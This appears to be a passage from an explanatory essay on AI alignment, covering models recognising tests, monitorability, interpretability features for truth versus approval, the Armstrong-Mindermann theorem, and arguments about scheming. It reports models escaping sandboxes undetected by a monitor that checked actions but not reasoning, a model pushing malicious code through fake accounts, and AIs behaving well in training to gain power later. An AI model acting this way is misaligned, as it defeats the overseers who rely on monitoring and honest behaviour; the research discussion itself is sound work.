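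Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since it may come from the model's goal or from the model recognising the test. Newer Claude models behaved better in the replayed scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement.

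Developers can make tests harder to recognise, and AISI has built a tool that does this by simulating realistic deployment environments. Developers can also treat "this is a test" as a suspected cue and edit it, as peralice did, to see how much the behaviour changes. Adding the cue is easy, but removing every sign of a test is hard, and developers may not know which signs the model uses.

Another option is to watch the model in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report on the same work, found that some properties this depends on are weakening faster than they expected. In one experiment, models tried to escape from a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that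 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Reading a model's written reasoning may also reveal less than it used to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could presumably work out, without writing it down, that it is being tested.

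### Could people recognise a feature for truth?

To repair a goal with SHIFT, people would read the internal features behind an agent's answers and switch off those that represent the evaluator's opinion. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only training strategies that depend on the agent's behaviour.

The difficulty is telling the features apart. Suppose one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, and another by whether smart humans think they are true. Both use a language model that knows more than any human, and they agree on every statement people can check. Someone who read the passages that most activate a feature for "true" would find true statements, but they would also find true statements if the feature were for "true according to smart humans".

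The two features would differ only on statements that smart humans get wrong, and the people reading those statements would probably make the same mistakes. If the features differed on one passage in 1,000, a person who read 20 passages would have about a 2% chance of seeing such a case. Someone who did see one would probably conclude that the feature for truth was faulty, and might remove it. Instead of telling two classifiers apart, the developers would have to tell two features apart, which is equally hard.

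Some features would still reveal an approval-seeking agent. If a feature representing the questioner's intelligence affected which answer the agent gave, and not just its wording, people would have good reason to be suspicious.

Researchers could interpret a feature by looking at which other features affect it and which ones it affects. A feature for what people believe might depend on features that represent what people have seen or been taught, while a feature for truth might depend more directly on the evidence. *Sparse Feature Circuits* includes an automatically compiled catalogue of thousands of such networks of features, which could be a starting point. But the neighbouring features need interpreting too, so this helps only if some of them are easier to recognise than the original feature.

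Another approach is to choose problems in which the unwanted goal requires the model to represent something that the intended goal does not. In one example, cameras monitor a diamond in a vault. One classifier reports whether the diamond is still there, and the other reports whether the cameras show it there. The two give the same answer until someone tampers with the cameras. The second classifier always depends on the cameras, and a person could recognise a feature for cameras far more easily than one for truth. The test is less clear-cut if the first classifier also uses the footage as evidence, because people would then have to judge whether the model was using the cameras to find out about the diamond or only to report what they showed.

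The audit that cheema discusses applies something like both ideas. "This is a test" is a more recognisable thought than "this is true", and a high score required a link between that thought and a choice the model made. The audit may therefore be a practical way to look for one kind of unwanted goal. It does not test whether anyone can separate truth from human belief. It is also hard to know how accurate the scores are without cases in which the investigators already know whether awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour.

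### Simplicity and the goals behind behaviour

To apply a simplicity prior to a goal, developers would look for the simplest account of what the agent is trying to achieve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this does not work even for an observer who knows exactly what the agent does in every situation. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the mathematics applies equally to a trained agent.

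They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if

p(R) = π.

Every reward function is compatible with the observed policy π, because the agent's planner could be one that ignores its input and always produces π. Observation alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

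Suppose that a mouse always goes to the cheese instead of the corner. At least four pairs explain this.

| Reward function | Planner | What this implies about the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese is good | Chooses the best option | It wants the cheese and gets it |
| Cheese is bad | Chooses the worst option | It hates the cheese and always fails to avoid it |
| Everything is worth zero | Always produces π | It wants nothing |
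| 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | It wants to do exactly what it does |

The second row is an example of a general construction. For any planner p, define the opposite planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π,

so reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. In an ordinary programming language, this means replacing a search for the maximum with a search for the minimum and changing a sign, which hardly affects the length of the description. A simplicity prior therefore cannot reliably distinguish an agent's goal from its exact opposite.

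The last two rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, and their result for these is stronger. Given any compatible pair, one can calculate the policy and then build either degenerate pair with a few more simple operations. If a language can express those operations in at most c bits, the degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. This holds for every policy, so these empty explanations are always among the simplest.

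Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable account of a person's goals and biases is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. Such an account would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so the account would have to specify whose judgement it follows. The conjecture is plausible for humans but less certain for a small agent in a maze, whose mistakes may be easy to describe.

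The description language matters too, because the theorem applies only to languages in which the basic operations are short. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition.

The theorem matters less for repair than it may seem, because developers mainly want to know what an agent will do, and a goal paired with its planner predicts the same actions as the opposite goal paired with the opposite planner. Being unable to tell which pair is right does no harm unless someone uses the goal without its planner. For example, if developers inferred a reward function from an agent's behaviour and trained a more capable agent to maximise it, getting the sign wrong would be disastrous. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to quantify the general risk of acting without knowing the true reward function. For any policy, there is some reward function under which the policy's shortfall from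 the best policy is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The theorem also explains why developers need an extra assumption to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues treated surplus keys as a sign that an agent overvalued keys, they assumed the agent was reasonably good at getting what it wanted. An agent that hated keys and was very bad at avoiding them would have behaved the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative assumptions. They argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want even though the theorem applies to human observers too.

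### Does simplicity favour misaligned goals?

A separate dispute is about which goals training tends to produce. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether an AI might behave well in training in order to gain power later. One argument for this possibility is based on simplicity. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this behaviour, because an AI that keeps its goal and gains power can pursue that goal more effectively. Training that favours simplicity can therefore settle on the simplest of a very large number of long-term goals, whereas the intended goal is a single target that may take a long description to specify.

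Under a strict simplicity prior, if the simplest long-term goal were 20 bits shorter than the intended one, it would be favoured by about a million to one. This holds even if no one knows what the simplest long-term goal is.

But the difference in length may be much smaller if the model already has the concepts it needs. About 20 bits are enough to pick out any one of a million concepts, because 2^20 is about 1.05 million. If a network represents a million concepts and "what the developers intend" is one of them, specifying the intended goal takes at most 20 bits, even though writing it out in full might take millions. Twenty bits is tiny compared with the size of a large network, and Carlsmith gives the simplicity argument only limited weight. Whether 20 bits would still matter depends on how closely real training follows the strict prior, which nobody has established.

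Simplicity can also count against scheming. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger and colleagues are optimistic that models trained only to predict might avoid scheming, because prediction is a simple goal. Carlsmith also cites an argument from an anonymous 2022 post that a prior favouring fast as well as short programs probably works against deception. A scheming model has to work out that pleasing its evaluator serves some other purpose, which takes computation that a model with the intended goal does not need.

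Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the best-known case against this line of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They point out that the same kind of counting would imply that neural networks never work on new data, because the great majority of functions that fit a training set give useless answers elsewhere. Yet trained networks usually generalise well, so the number of possible bad outcomes doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. They also doubt that a network has a separate component that holds its goal. If goals are only a convenient way to describe many learned habits, training does not choose among goals by length.

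Defenders of the counting argument, such as Evan Hubinger, replied that shorter programs should count for more. Most functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere have very long descriptions, so a count weighted this way correctly predicts that networks generalise. This answers the objection about new data but makes the original argument much weaker, because the number of misaligned goals is no longer enough to support its conclusion. The conclusion now depends on whether some of those goals are shorter than the intended goal when described in the terms a particular network uses.

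Experiments can address part of this question. Brown and Young successfully predicted agents' preferences, which supports Belrose and Pope's view that researchers should measure the biases of training rather than infer them from a count of possible goals. The goals those biases favour are less reassuring, because a cross shape mattered most to the agents and the colour black least, and nothing in that ranking reflects what a developer might want.

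There are reasonable arguments both for and against the approval goal being the longer one. Predicting what an engineer will say about a program seems to require knowing both whether the program works and how the engineer goes wrong, which would make the approval goal longer. But a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, which records what they believe. The model may therefore already have the concept of "what an expert would say" but need to construct the concept of "what is true, even where every expert is wrong".
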